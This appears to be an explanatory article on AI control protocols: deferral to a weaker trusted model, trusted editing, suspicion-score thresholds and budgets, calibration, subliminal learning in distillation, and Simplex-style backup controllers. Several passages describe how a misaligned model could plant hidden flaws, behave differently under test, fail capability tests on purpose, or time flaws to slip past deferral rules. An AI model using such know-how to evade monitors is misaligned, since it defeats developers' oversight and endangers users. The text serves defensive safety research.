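# Defer-to-trusted, trusted editing and adaptive protocol selection in AI control

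## A strong model that is not trusted and a weak one that is

AI control is a branch of AI safety research on how to get useful work from an AI model that might be working against the people who run it, without first settling whether it is. One family of methods pairs a strong model that the developer does not trust with a weaker one that it does. When the strong model's work looks suspicious, the weaker model can do the task itself or rewrite the strong model's version. The developer can also make the arrangement stricter or looser as it learns more about the strong model. Researchers have tested such arrangements on language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats control as one of four main areas of safety research, at a time when leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI.

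Suppose a developer lets a coding assistant maintain an online shop. Someone asks for a refund button. The assistant writes the code, the code passes the automatic tests, and within the hour it is handling customers' money, though nobody has read every line. Working this way is not unusual. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes a "large majority" of the code that enters the company's own production systems.

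Nearly every change will be what the developer wanted. The worry is a rare harmful one, such as a refund button that works but also exposes customers' card details. Tests and reviews catch many honest mistakes of this sort. A deliberate flaw is harder to catch, because a capable model that meant harm could put it somewhere the tests do not cover.

### The terms

The *untrusted model* is the stronger of the two models. It might be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developer does not share. The developer may have no evidence that the model has misbehaved, and may think it very probably harmless, but still lack the assurance to let it work unchecked. The developer's *credence* is the probability they assign to the untrusted model being misaligned. For the shop, it might be 2%.

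The *trusted model* is weaker, but the developer has judged it safe enough to rely on, either because of its values or because it is not capable of serious deliberate harm. It can also write a refund button, but it is less likely to write a good one.

Each output of the untrusted model gets a *suspicion score*, which is higher when the output looks more likely to be harmful. The trusted model can produce the score by reading the code. If the score is high, the developer has at least two options short of stopping work. *Deferral* means discarding the untrusted model's output and using the trusted model's output instead, so the shop gets a refund button that the weaker model wrote from scratch. *Trusted editing* means having the trusted model rewrite the untrusted model's output, keeping what is useful and removing what may be harmful. Because the weaker model starts from the suspicious code,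 editing preserves more of the strong model's skill than deferral does, but it may also leave more harmful code in place.

A *micro-protocol* is a rule for handling a single output or task. Two examples are "defer whenever the suspicion score is above 0.8" and "have the trusted model edit everything that touches payments". A *macro-protocol* is a rule for choosing among micro-protocols over a whole deployment as evidence comes in. For example, the developer might begin with the 0.8 rule, lower the threshold to 0.5 if three changes in one week score above 0.9, and return to 0.8 after a month without high scores.

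Both choices involve looking at suspicious code and deciding how strict to be, but they differ in scope. The choice about the refund button concerns one piece of code, and a mistake results in one bad change or one needlessly clumsy button. The choice about the deployment uses the whole history of scores and sets the terms for thousands of future outputs. Two developers could treat today's refund button identically and still be running quite different macro-protocols, because one would become stricter after a week of worrying scores and the other never would.

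### Two grounds for trust

A developer might trust a model because it has reason to think the model has good values and would not sabotage the developer's work even if it could. It might also trust a model because it has reason to think the model is too limited to do serious deliberate harm even if it tried. Either reason is enough, but the developer would need to establish them in quite different ways.

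A developer can test the claim that a model has limited ability by setting it tasks as demanding as the feared harm in a closed environment, training it to succeed at them, and counting its failures. Repeated failure under those conditions is fairly direct evidence for the claim. The claim that a model has good values is harder to test because it covers what the model would do in every situation it might meet, including those the developer cannot stage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can put a model into every possible environment and that the company has to rely on proxies.

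The proxies have a weakness: a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself heeded warnings *more* often in production than in comparable test cases, although one would expect them to behave better under test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the tests seem to be of some use for ranking models. But trust depends on how often a model would misbehave, and the gap between test and production makes that rate hard to estimate from test results.

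A model could also fail tests of ability on purpose. But it would have to keep failing while the developer trains it to succeed, and a weak model is less likely to manage that than a strong one. Evidence about a model's values also depends partly on evidence about its ability, because finding no misbehaviour counts in the model's favour only to the extent that the model could not have hidden it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's strongest models as of July 2026, relies on evidence about ability in this way. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. Several later claims depend on this one, including the claim that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations has probably not gone unnoticed. The first limitation the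 report lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

Three staff at METR, an organisation that independently assesses the risks of AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, and they too based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, thought the company's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the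 conclusions did not change.

These were among the strongest models available, the kind a cautious developer would put in the untrusted role. If limited ability is most of the argument even for them, it should be a larger part of the argument for a much weaker model. Anthropic (2025) made a broadly similar argument in an older pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4. It drew on tests of both ability and behaviour, and was most reassured about harms that would require long, highly reliable work without detection.

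Limited ability is a reason to trust a model only until the model becomes more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A developer that trusts a model because it is weak has to test it again whenever it gives the model new training or better tools, and has to expect that some later version will be too capable to trust on that basis.

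### What a small model can pick up from a large one

Once a developer has found a model weak enough to trust, the most worrying thing that could undermine that trust is the model's training data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers commonly build small models by *distillation*, which means training a small "student" on the outputs of a large "teacher". If the teacher is the untrusted model, the trusted model has learned from the same outputs that worried the developer.

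Distillation is designed to pass on ability, so ability tests run before it are out of date. It is less obvious whether distillation also passes on values. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that it may do so even if a developer reads through the training data and removes anything sinister. They called this effect *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In their basic experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal after training, it sometimes names the cat, and does so more often than before. To check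 that training on number lists alone does not cause this change, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) added a control student, trained in the same way on lists from a teacher without the instruction.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a handful of animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose weights are public. Computer code and written-out reasoning could carry a trait as well as numbers could. Harmful traits can also pass to the student, not only preferences such as a fondness for cats. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) takes the results to mean that a student is likely to inherit malicious traits from a teacher that has them, and that filtering the data by meaning will not prevent this.

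This may be less of a concern for someone choosing a trusted model if the effect is fragile, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA trains a model with fewer resources by freezing its original weights *W*₀ and learning a small correction, so that the new weights are *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*. The matrices *B* and *A* hold the correction, α scales it, and the rank *r* limits how complicated it can be. In their experiments, the trait transferred at middling ranks, weakened at very low and very high ones, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on whether the test opened with the same standing instructions as the training. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training at rank 32, it did so 50.4% of the time with those instructions and 12.9% without them.

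That is somewhat reassuring, since a developer building a small model for real use will often train all its weights. But OpenAI gives no details of how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues concentrated on models with public weights, and their explanation may not cover the GPT models.

A shared origin matters too. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between models with different starting points. For a while this looked like a natural safeguard, since a small model is ordinarily a different network from a large one. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) both cite later work in which traits did pass between different models when the training data was ordinary language on a broad range of subjects, which is roughly what distillation uses.

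Repeating the training does not seem to make the problem worse. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through successive rounds in which each student became the next teacher. The traits faded or held steady, except in rare runs where one grew stronger and the model's writing got worse. But according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the teacher's own, so a developer that tests only for the trait it fears could miss the change.

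Most of this evidence concerns traits such as a favourite animal, which are very different from a disposition to sabotage an online shop. But a mistake could do serious harm, because the whole arrangement depends on the trusted model. If it shares the untrusted model's aims, deferral replaces one suspect refund button with another, and the suspicion scores are of little use. It is sensible to pick a trusted model that learned nothing from the untrusted one. A developer that cannot do so should rely on the trusted model's limited ability, and should test that ability after the distillation.

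### The frontier and its two ends

A developer who has a trusted model still has to decide how much to use it. *Usefulness* is how much of the intended work gets done, measured here as the share of tasks completed correctly. *Safety*, for the shop, is the chance that no seriously harmful change reaches the live system.

At one extreme, the developer uses only the trusted model, which gets, say, 60% of tasks right. Its failures should then be honest errors, and how unlikely deliberate harm is depends on how strong the grounds for trusting the model are. At the other extreme, the developer uses the untrusted model unchecked and gets 90% of tasks right. The chance of deliberate harm is then the developer's credence that the model is misaligned, multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model would succeed in doing serious damage. If the credence is 2% and the chance of success is 50%, the risk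 is 1%. A clothing shop might tolerate that risk and a hospital surely would not, since it depends on what could go wrong.

A developer can also defer on only some tasks. The simplest way is to toss a coin for each task and defer on heads. Usefulness is then 75, halfway between 60 for always deferring and 90 for never deferring, and a single planted flaw has a 50% chance of being discarded. (If the model plants five flaws and only one has to get through, the chance of discarding them all is about 3%.) Suppose instead that the developer defers on the tenth of outputs with the highest suspicion scores, and that a planted flaw falls in that tenth half the time. A single flaw is as likely to be discarded as with the coin, but usefulness is 87.

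The *safety–usefulness frontier* is the set of arrangements in which the developer can gain safety only by giving up usefulness, and vice versa. Where it lies depends heavily on the suspicion scores. If they are good, the first few deferrals add a lot of safety for little lost work, and the last few add hardly any. If they are no better than chance, the developer is in effect deferring at random. The usefulness figure of 87 is also probably a little high, because it assumes that the suspicious tasks are typical. They may well be the intricate ones, where the weaker model is furthest behind. If the untrusted model gets 80% of those right and the trusted model 20%, usefulness drops to 84.

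Products that hand flagged requests to a weaker model already operate somewhere between the two ends. Deciding exactly when to replace an output is a problem for decision theory, but how much usefulness each replacement loses depends on the gap between the two models, which was 30 tasks in 100 for the shop. That gap widens as the untrusted model gets stronger. Strengthening the trusted model would narrow it, but if the developer trusts that model only because it is weak, any gain in its usefulness weakens the reason for trusting it.

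## When to replace an output with the weaker model's

Researchers studied when to discard a machine's answer long before language models existed. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters, which can either guess at a smudged character or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow treated this choice as a problem in decision theory, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

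Chow's rule says that the machine should reject an input *x* when *r*(*x*) > ε, where *r*(*x*) is the expected loss from its best guess and ε is the loss from rejecting. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) sets out this general form. If every misreading counts as a loss of 1, *r*(*x*) is the probability of a misreading. If using a clerk's time counts as a fifth of that loss, the machine should reject any character that it has more than a 20% chance of misreading.

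Someone who cannot say how bad a rejection is compared with an error can set a target error rate instead. Work on *selective prediction* measures a system's *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, and its *risk*, the error rate among those answers. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls the relationship between the two the risk–coverage trade-off. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) lets the user choose an acceptable risk and then finds a threshold that meets it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the system's top five guesses would miss the right label for at most 2% of the images it answered, and the system still answered for almost 60% of the test images.

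Risk (the share of answers that are wrong) and coverage (the share of questions answered) mean little separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but this doesn't show which is better at choosing when to answer, because the second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. They therefore compare methods only at equal coverage. Deferral rules for the online shop likewise need to be compared at equal replacement rates, since a rule that replaces half of all outputs will usually look safer than one that replaces 5%.

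Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to make a language model abstain. The first trains the model to decide for itself when to say that it does not know. The second trains it only to answer well, and uses a separate confidence score with an adjustable threshold to determine when it abstains. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the separate score gave an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods of the first kind. A further reason not to let an untrusted model choose which of its own outputs to submit for replacement is that it might be sabotaging the work.

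### Deferring to something better

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for rejection, regardless of how good the person who takes over is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed *learning to defer*, in which a model can pass a case to an outside decision-maker and takes that decision-maker's abilities into account. In the paper's experiments, models that learned to defer were more accurate at every rate of deferral than models that only learned to reject, because they adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses.

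For two models, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule. Let η₁(*x*) and η₂(*x*) be the probabilities that the first and second model get *x* right, and let *c* be the cost of calling the second. The system should defer when

η₂(*x*) − η₁(*x*) > *c*.

The rule generalises a result from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), which covers the case where *c* is zero. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) states it for any number of experts and any kind of loss: send each input to the expert with the lowest sum of expected loss and fee.

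*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applied deferral to language models that act step by step. The researchers gave a small model household tasks in a text-based simulated home, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. At each step the small model proposed an action, and the researchers computed its uncertainty from the probabilities it had assigned to the words of the proposal. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, a large model chose the action instead. The researchers set the threshold using 100 practice episodes, aiming for about five deferrals per episode, and compared the result with deferring at random at the same average rate.

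The small model, Qwen3-80B, succeeded in 68.3% of episodes alone, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 78.3%. The small model's success rate rose to 77.0% when GPT-5.2 took over random steps, and to 80.8% when GPT-5.2 took over the uncertain steps, about 15% of the total. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any help. Choosing the uncertain steps instead of random ones added 3.8 points, not much more than the statistical noise in a single comparison, although it did better for every pair of models and in both simulated environments.

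Random deferral helps in that experiment because the large model is better, as the fallback usually is. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025), for example, describes deferral as a way to pass uncertain cases to "more complex and more accurate experts". In AI control, the fallback is worse. The shop's untrusted model gets 90% of tasks right and its trusted model gets 60%, so the left side of Jitkrittum and colleagues' inequality averages −0.3. A developer who cared only about correct answers would defer only on the rare task where the weaker model happened to be better. The reason to defer must be the harm that the untrusted model might do, and every deferral loses some usefulness.

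### The deferral inequality

The developer can derive a rule for when to replace an output by comparing the expected values of keeping and replacing it. Let π be the probability that the output is harmful, and let *H* be the damage if it is, measured in completed tasks. For example, *H* = 10 means the developer would give up ten completed tasks to avoid one harmful output. Let *u*<sub>U</sub> and *u*<sub>T</sub> be the probabilities that the untrusted and trusted models complete the task correctly.

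Keeping the output is worth *u*<sub>U</sub> − π*H* on average. If the trusted model's output is harmless, replacing it is worth *u*<sub>T</sub>. The developer should therefore defer when *u*<sub>T</sub> > *u*<sub>U</sub> − π*H*, which rearranges to

π*H* > *u*<sub>U</sub> − *u*<sub>T</sub>.

The left side is the expected harm that deferral avoids, and the right side is the expected work it loses. For the shop, the gap on the right is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. With *H* = 10, the developer should defer when π is above 0.3/10, or 3%.

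This threshold is low, since 97 of every 100 outputs at that level are harmless. It falls further as the stakes rise, to 0.3% for *H* = 100 and 0.03% for *H* = 1,000. For *H* below 0.3, deferral is never worthwhile, because the lost work would outweigh even certain harm. The threshold rises with the gap between the models' success rates. If a new untrusted model got 95% of tasks right while the trusted model stayed at 60%, the threshold would rise from 3% to 3.5%.

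Some of the simplifications matter more than others. The inequality counts a harmful output as useful if it also does what the customer asked, like a refund button that works but exposes card details. If the developer counts it as a failure, the threshold drops only from 3% to about 2.8%. The assumption that the trusted output is harmless matters a good deal more. If the trusted model's output has its own probability π<sub>T</sub> of being harmful, the left side becomes (π − π<sub>T</sub>)*H*, and with π<sub>T</sub> at 1% the threshold rises to 4%. If the two models share aims, π<sub>T</sub> may be about as large as π, and deferral then only loses work. (Having the trusted model rewrite the output is a third option, which the developer can compare in the same way.)

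Small mistakes in applying the inequality lead to only small expected losses. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong deferral decision is proportional to how far the case lies from the boundary, and the same holds here. If the threshold is 3%, keeping an output with a 3.5% chance of harm loses an expected 0.05 tasks, while keeping one with a 50% chance loses 4.7. Dangerous outputs that receive very low scores are therefore a bigger concern for a developer than the exact position of the threshold.

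### Thresholds and budgets

The developer observes a suspicion score rather than π itself, and a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of harm. But if π always rises with the score, then some score corresponds to a π of 3%, and the developer can defer on every output that scores above it. This turns the inequality into a micro-protocol such as "defer whenever the suspicion score is above 0.8".

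To find that score, a developer needs a fairly good idea of what the scores mean. A developer who lacks one can set a budget instead, such as "replace the most suspicious 5% of outputs". Franc and colleagues proved that a fixed penalty for rejection, a limit on the error rate and a target for coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on expected loss. With a coverage target, applying the rule only requires ranking the cases correctly, so a developer who trusts the ranking but not the scores' exact values can still use a budget.

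A budget also implies a value for *H*. Suppose the last output to fall within the 5% has a 1% chance of being harmful. A developer who stops there is acting as though *H* were 0.3/0.01 = 30. If they would give up far more than thirty tasks to avoid a leak of card details, the budget is too small.

If the trusted model rates suspicion from 1 to 10, many outputs will share a score, so a cutoff score may not select exactly the share the developer wants to replace. For example, suppose the target is 5%, and 3% of outputs score 9 or 10 while another 4% score 8. The developer then replaces all the 9s and 10s and a random half of the 8s. The optimal rule that Franc and colleagues derive includes this kind of random choice at the cutoff.

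Thresholds and budgets behave differently when the share of alarming outputs changes. In a quiet month, a 5% budget still replaces 5% of outputs, nearly all of them harmless, and in a month when a tenth of the outputs look alarming, it still replaces only 5%. A threshold would replace fewer outputs in the first month and more in the second, as the inequality implies it should. However, the loss of quality is easier to predict with a budget, and a drift in the scores can't make it replace every output, or none, without anyone noticing.

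A system can defer at the right overall rate but on the wrong tasks. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics questions itself, and tests showed that it could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. If it had never deferred, 81.8% would have been correct. Reinforcement learning that directly rewarded correct decisions raised their accuracy to 87.8%.

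Ranking outputs by suspicion alone also ignores how well the trusted model would handle each case. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that deferring based on the first model's confidence is optimal when that confidence ranks cases in the same order as the difference between the two models' chances of being correct. It can fail badly when the second model is good at some cases and poor at others, because the system may then defer cases that the second model handles even worse than the first. A weak trusted model can be uneven in this way, nearly as good as the untrusted model on simple changes but much worse on intricate ones.

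Suppose two outputs each have a 4% chance of being harmful, and *H* = 10. One changes the wording on a page, where the gap between the models is 0.1. The other recalculates sales tax, where the gap is 0.6. The thresholds are 1% and 6%, so the developer should replace the wording change and keep the tax calculation. This is a concern because flaws are easier to hide in the more intricate task, and an untrusted model that anticipated the rule could save its flaws for such tasks. The developer can partly correct for this by using a larger *H* for code that handles money. With *H* = 20 for the tax calculation, its threshold falls to 3% and the developer should replace both outputs.

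### What deferral costs the shop

If flagged tasks are of ordinary difficulty, each percentage point of deferral lowers the shop's usefulness by 0.3 points. Replacing 5% of outputs therefore leaves 88.5% of tasks completed correctly, and replacing 50% leaves 75%, the same as deferring on a random half of tasks.

The loss is larger if the flagged tasks are the intricate ones. For the most suspicious 5%, take the same success rates on intricate tasks as before, 80% and 20%. For the 50% case, suppose that the more suspicious half of all tasks is also the harder half, where the two models get 82% and 35% right. (On the easier half they would then get 98% and 85%, which keeps the overall averages at 90% and 60%.)

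| Share of outputs replaced | Usefulness if flagged tasks are typical | Usefulness if flagged tasks are hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 66.5% |

Hard tasks double the loss from the small budget, from 1.5 points to 3. They increase the loss from the large budget by a smaller proportion, from 15 points to 23.5, because half of all tasks cannot be as unusual as the top 5%. The loss from the small budget is still tolerable, since replacing 5% of outputs can never reduce the score by more than 5 points. The loss would reach 5 points only if the untrusted model had got all of those outputs right and the trusted model got them all wrong.

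Deferring on harder tasks does not always lose more performance, however, because the loss depends on how much better the untrusted model would have done, and both models fail on some hard tasks. In the household tasks that Piatrashyn and colleagues used, deferrals clustered late in the episodes because a failing small model became more uncertain the further it went wrong. If suspicion scores also rise when a model is failing, many flagged outputs will be ones the untrusted model was getting wrong anyway, and replacing them will lose little. The developer can check this by running the trusted model on a sample of flagged tasks and applying the same tests to both models' outputs.

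Deferral also changes the work that comes after it. Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold on episodes in which the small model acted alone. Once the large model began to intervene, the small model encountered different situations, its uncertainty changed, and the number of deferrals differed slightly from the target. This difference could grow in a shop's code, where the untrusted model later builds on the replacements, so the developer would do well to set the threshold again after deferral has been running for a while.

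### Rare harm and false alarms

Applying the inequality requires a realistic value of π, which can be low even for an output that a good detector has flagged if harm is rare. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the untrusted model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would put a harmful flaw in one output in twenty. Any given output then has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Suppose also that the developer flags outputs above a certain suspicion score, and that this flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones.

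Out of 100,000 outputs, the developer should expect 100 to be harmful and the detector to flag 90 of those, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. A flagged output therefore has a 90/5,085, or about 1.8%, chance of being harmful, which is below the 3% threshold for *H* = 10. Replacing all the flagged outputs would lose about 1,526 completed tasks and prevent harm equivalent to losing 900. The developer should therefore keep them, even though the detector catches 90% of harmful outputs.

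Catching every harmful output would not change this, because π for a flagged output would still be only about 2% at the same false-alarm rate. Lowering the share of harmless outputs flagged from 5% to 2.5% would raise π to about 3.5% and make deferral worthwhile. When harm is rare, nearly all flagged outputs are harmless, so π for a flagged output depends largely on the false-alarm rate.

The decision also depends on the size of the harm, and ten completed tasks is a low estimate for a serious breach. About 10 of the 94,915 unflagged outputs are harmful, so π for that group is roughly 0.01%. With these numbers, the flag affects the decision only if *H* is between about 17 and 2,850. Below that range the developer should keep every output, and above it they should replace every output with the trusted model's. A better suspicion score widens the range.

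The averages also combine two different cases. Every flag is a false alarm if the untrusted model is aligned, but nearly half of the flagged outputs are harmful if it is misaligned. The probability that a flagged output is harmful therefore depends heavily on the developer's credence that the model is misaligned, and the threshold should change with that credence.

All of this assumes the developer knows the rates. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequencies, so that about 3% of the outputs given a 3% chance of harm are harmful. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. The shop could similarly use separate thresholds for payment code and page layout if its scores are too high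 for one and too low for the other.

An experiment on trivia questions shows how much calibration can matter when the ranking stays the same. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer the questions under two scoring rules. Under the stricter rule, a correct answer earned 0.15 points, a wrong answer lost 0.85 and abstaining scored zero, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 85%. Under the milder rule, the cut-off was 65%. The researchers asked the model to judge its own answers and released those whose estimated probability of being correct was above the cut-off.

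Averaged over the two settings, the filter released 71.0% of answers when it used the raw estimates. Of those, 35.7% were wrong, and the total score was worse than for a model that never answered. The researchers then used 500 other questions to convert the raw estimates into more realistic probabilities. This didn't change the ranking of the answers, but the filter released only 20.2% of them, of which 23.0% were wrong, and the score became positive. A separately trained selector did better, releasing 30.9% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong.

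The calibration did not survive a change of questions. On a second dataset, with the conversion carried over from the first, the trained selector released 9.5% of answers and 43.0% of those were wrong, slightly worse overall than never answering. The selector was still better than the original model at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its probabilities were simply too high for the new questions. (Automatic grading had marked some valid answers as wrong, but after a partial human review the average score was still slightly below zero.)

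Estimating the chance of harm is harder than estimating the chance that a trivia answer is wrong. Trivia questions have known answers, and the model may get half of them wrong. Harmful outputs are rare, and the developer may never have identified one. To check that outputs rated at 3% are harmful 3% of the time, the developer would need several hundred outputs with that rating and a reliable way to recognise the few harmful ones. Using a budget avoids some of this difficulty because it requires only a ranking of outputs by risk, but the developer still has to choose the budget's size.

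### Mistakes and intentions

The scores in these experiments estimate whether an answer is wrong, but the shop's developer needs to know whether an output is harmful, and above all whether the harm is deliberate.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates lying from hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce unfounded statements. It counts a model as lying if the model has the true answer but gives a false one because of some incentive, such as an instruction to act as a salesperson who must sell a product no matter what. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise requires both an intention and a behaviour. The model must deliberately conceal or fabricate information to create a belief that it considers false. Neither definition involves uncertainty. A model that leaves a flaw in the refund button on purpose may be able to write the button correctly, and may be as confident in the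 flawed code as it would be in good code. The measure of uncertainty that worked for household tasks could therefore easily miss the flaw.

More refined measures of uncertainty do not solve this problem. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty caused by noise in the data, which no amount of training removes, from uncertainty caused by too little training data, and proposes a rule for abstaining based only on the second. The distinction could help with the trusted model's judgements by separating code it finds suspicious from code of a kind it has rarely seen. But both kinds of uncertainty are reasons why a model might be unable to give the right answer, so measuring them does not show whether a model is deliberately giving a wrong one.

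Confusing the two questions loses completed tasks because the fallback model is weaker. A score that picks out honest mistakes is useful for deferring to a better model, but a weaker model often replaces one honest mistake with another. Suppose the developer flags 100 clumsy but innocent outputs. The untrusted model got 50 of them right, and the trusted model gets 20 right on the same tasks. Deferral then loses 30 completed tasks and prevents no deliberate harm. Deferring on a random sample of 100 tasks would also have lost 30, so a score that responds mainly to clumsiness may be no better than choosing outputs at random.

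The trusted model therefore has to judge what the code does and whether the task gives an innocent reason for it, not only whether the code is likely to work. To calibrate that judgement, the developer needs examples of deliberate flaws. The untrusted model may not have produced any that anyone has recognised, so people or other models will have to write them. The scores may then be accurate for these examples but much less accurate for the flaws the untrusted model would plant, just as Terven and colleagues' probabilities were too high once the questions changed.

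## What a fallback must guarantee: lessons from backup controllers

The deferral inequality assumes the developer knows how often the trusted model's output is harmful, and that the replacement arrives in time to prevent harm. Engineers who build backup controllers for aircraft and robots try to prove that the backup is safe and that it will take over early enough. A common design is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s and pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one.

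### Two controllers and a switch

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a control system with three parts. The *advanced controller* is built for performance and runs the machine in ordinary conditions. It may have bugs, or contain a neural network that nobody can fully analyse. The *baseline controller* does less, but engineers have certified in advance that it keeps the machine safe. The *decision module*, also certified, checks the machine's state at regular intervals and selects which controller runs it.

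Its decision depends on a distinction that Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) draw in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints, such as not touching a wall. It is *recoverable* if the baseline controller could take over at that point and keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. Every recoverable state is admissible, but in some admissible states the baseline controller can no longer prevent a violation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that has not hit a wall but is two feet from it and moving at 100 miles per hour.

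At each check, the decision module works out whether the advanced controller could take the machine out of the recoverable set before the next check. If it could, the *forward switching condition* holds and the baseline controller takes over. While the baseline controller is running, the module tests a *reverse switching condition* and hands control back once the machine is well inside the recoverable set.

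The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and neither controller can take it from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. The proof does not depend on how good the advanced controller is, so engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing the proof.

### Why the switch comes early

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at *v* = 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by *a* = 5 m/s every second. It needs *v*²/2*a* = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall the car is still in an admissible state, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at 10 m/s.

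The decision module cannot wait until 40 metres either. Suppose it checks every half second, and the advanced controller can accelerate by 3 m/s every second. In the worst case, the car is 10.4 metres closer by the next check and travelling at 21.5 m/s, which raises its stopping distance to 46.2 metres. The module therefore has to switch when the wall is still 56.6 metres away, even if the advanced controller was about to brake.

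Handing control back requires a larger margin than taking it away, because otherwise control could flip back and forth at every check. At 20 m/s, the backup takes over 16.6 metres before the last point at which the car could stop. Mehmood and colleagues multiply this margin by some number of steps for the return. If the number is three, the advanced controller loses control at about 57 metres and, at the same speed, regains it only beyond about 90 metres. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the danger condition lapses, and *latched* if it waits for a separate release condition, such as a person's approval.

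These distances all assume a known braking rate. On a wet road, where the brakes slow the car by only 4 m/s every second, the module should switch at 68 metres. If it waits until 56.6 metres, the car could hit the wall at nearly 10 m/s. Assuming wet-road braking on a dry road is safe, but it takes control from the better controller 12 metres too soon. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this loss of performance in a path-following robot. They calculate in advance which states are recoverable under various conditions. While the robot runs, the decision module uses the set of recoverable states that fits the current conditions, and can choose among several backup controllers.

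### Checking plans instead of controllers

A baseline controller that engineers can prove safe is often hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need one, because it checks each plan while the machine is running.

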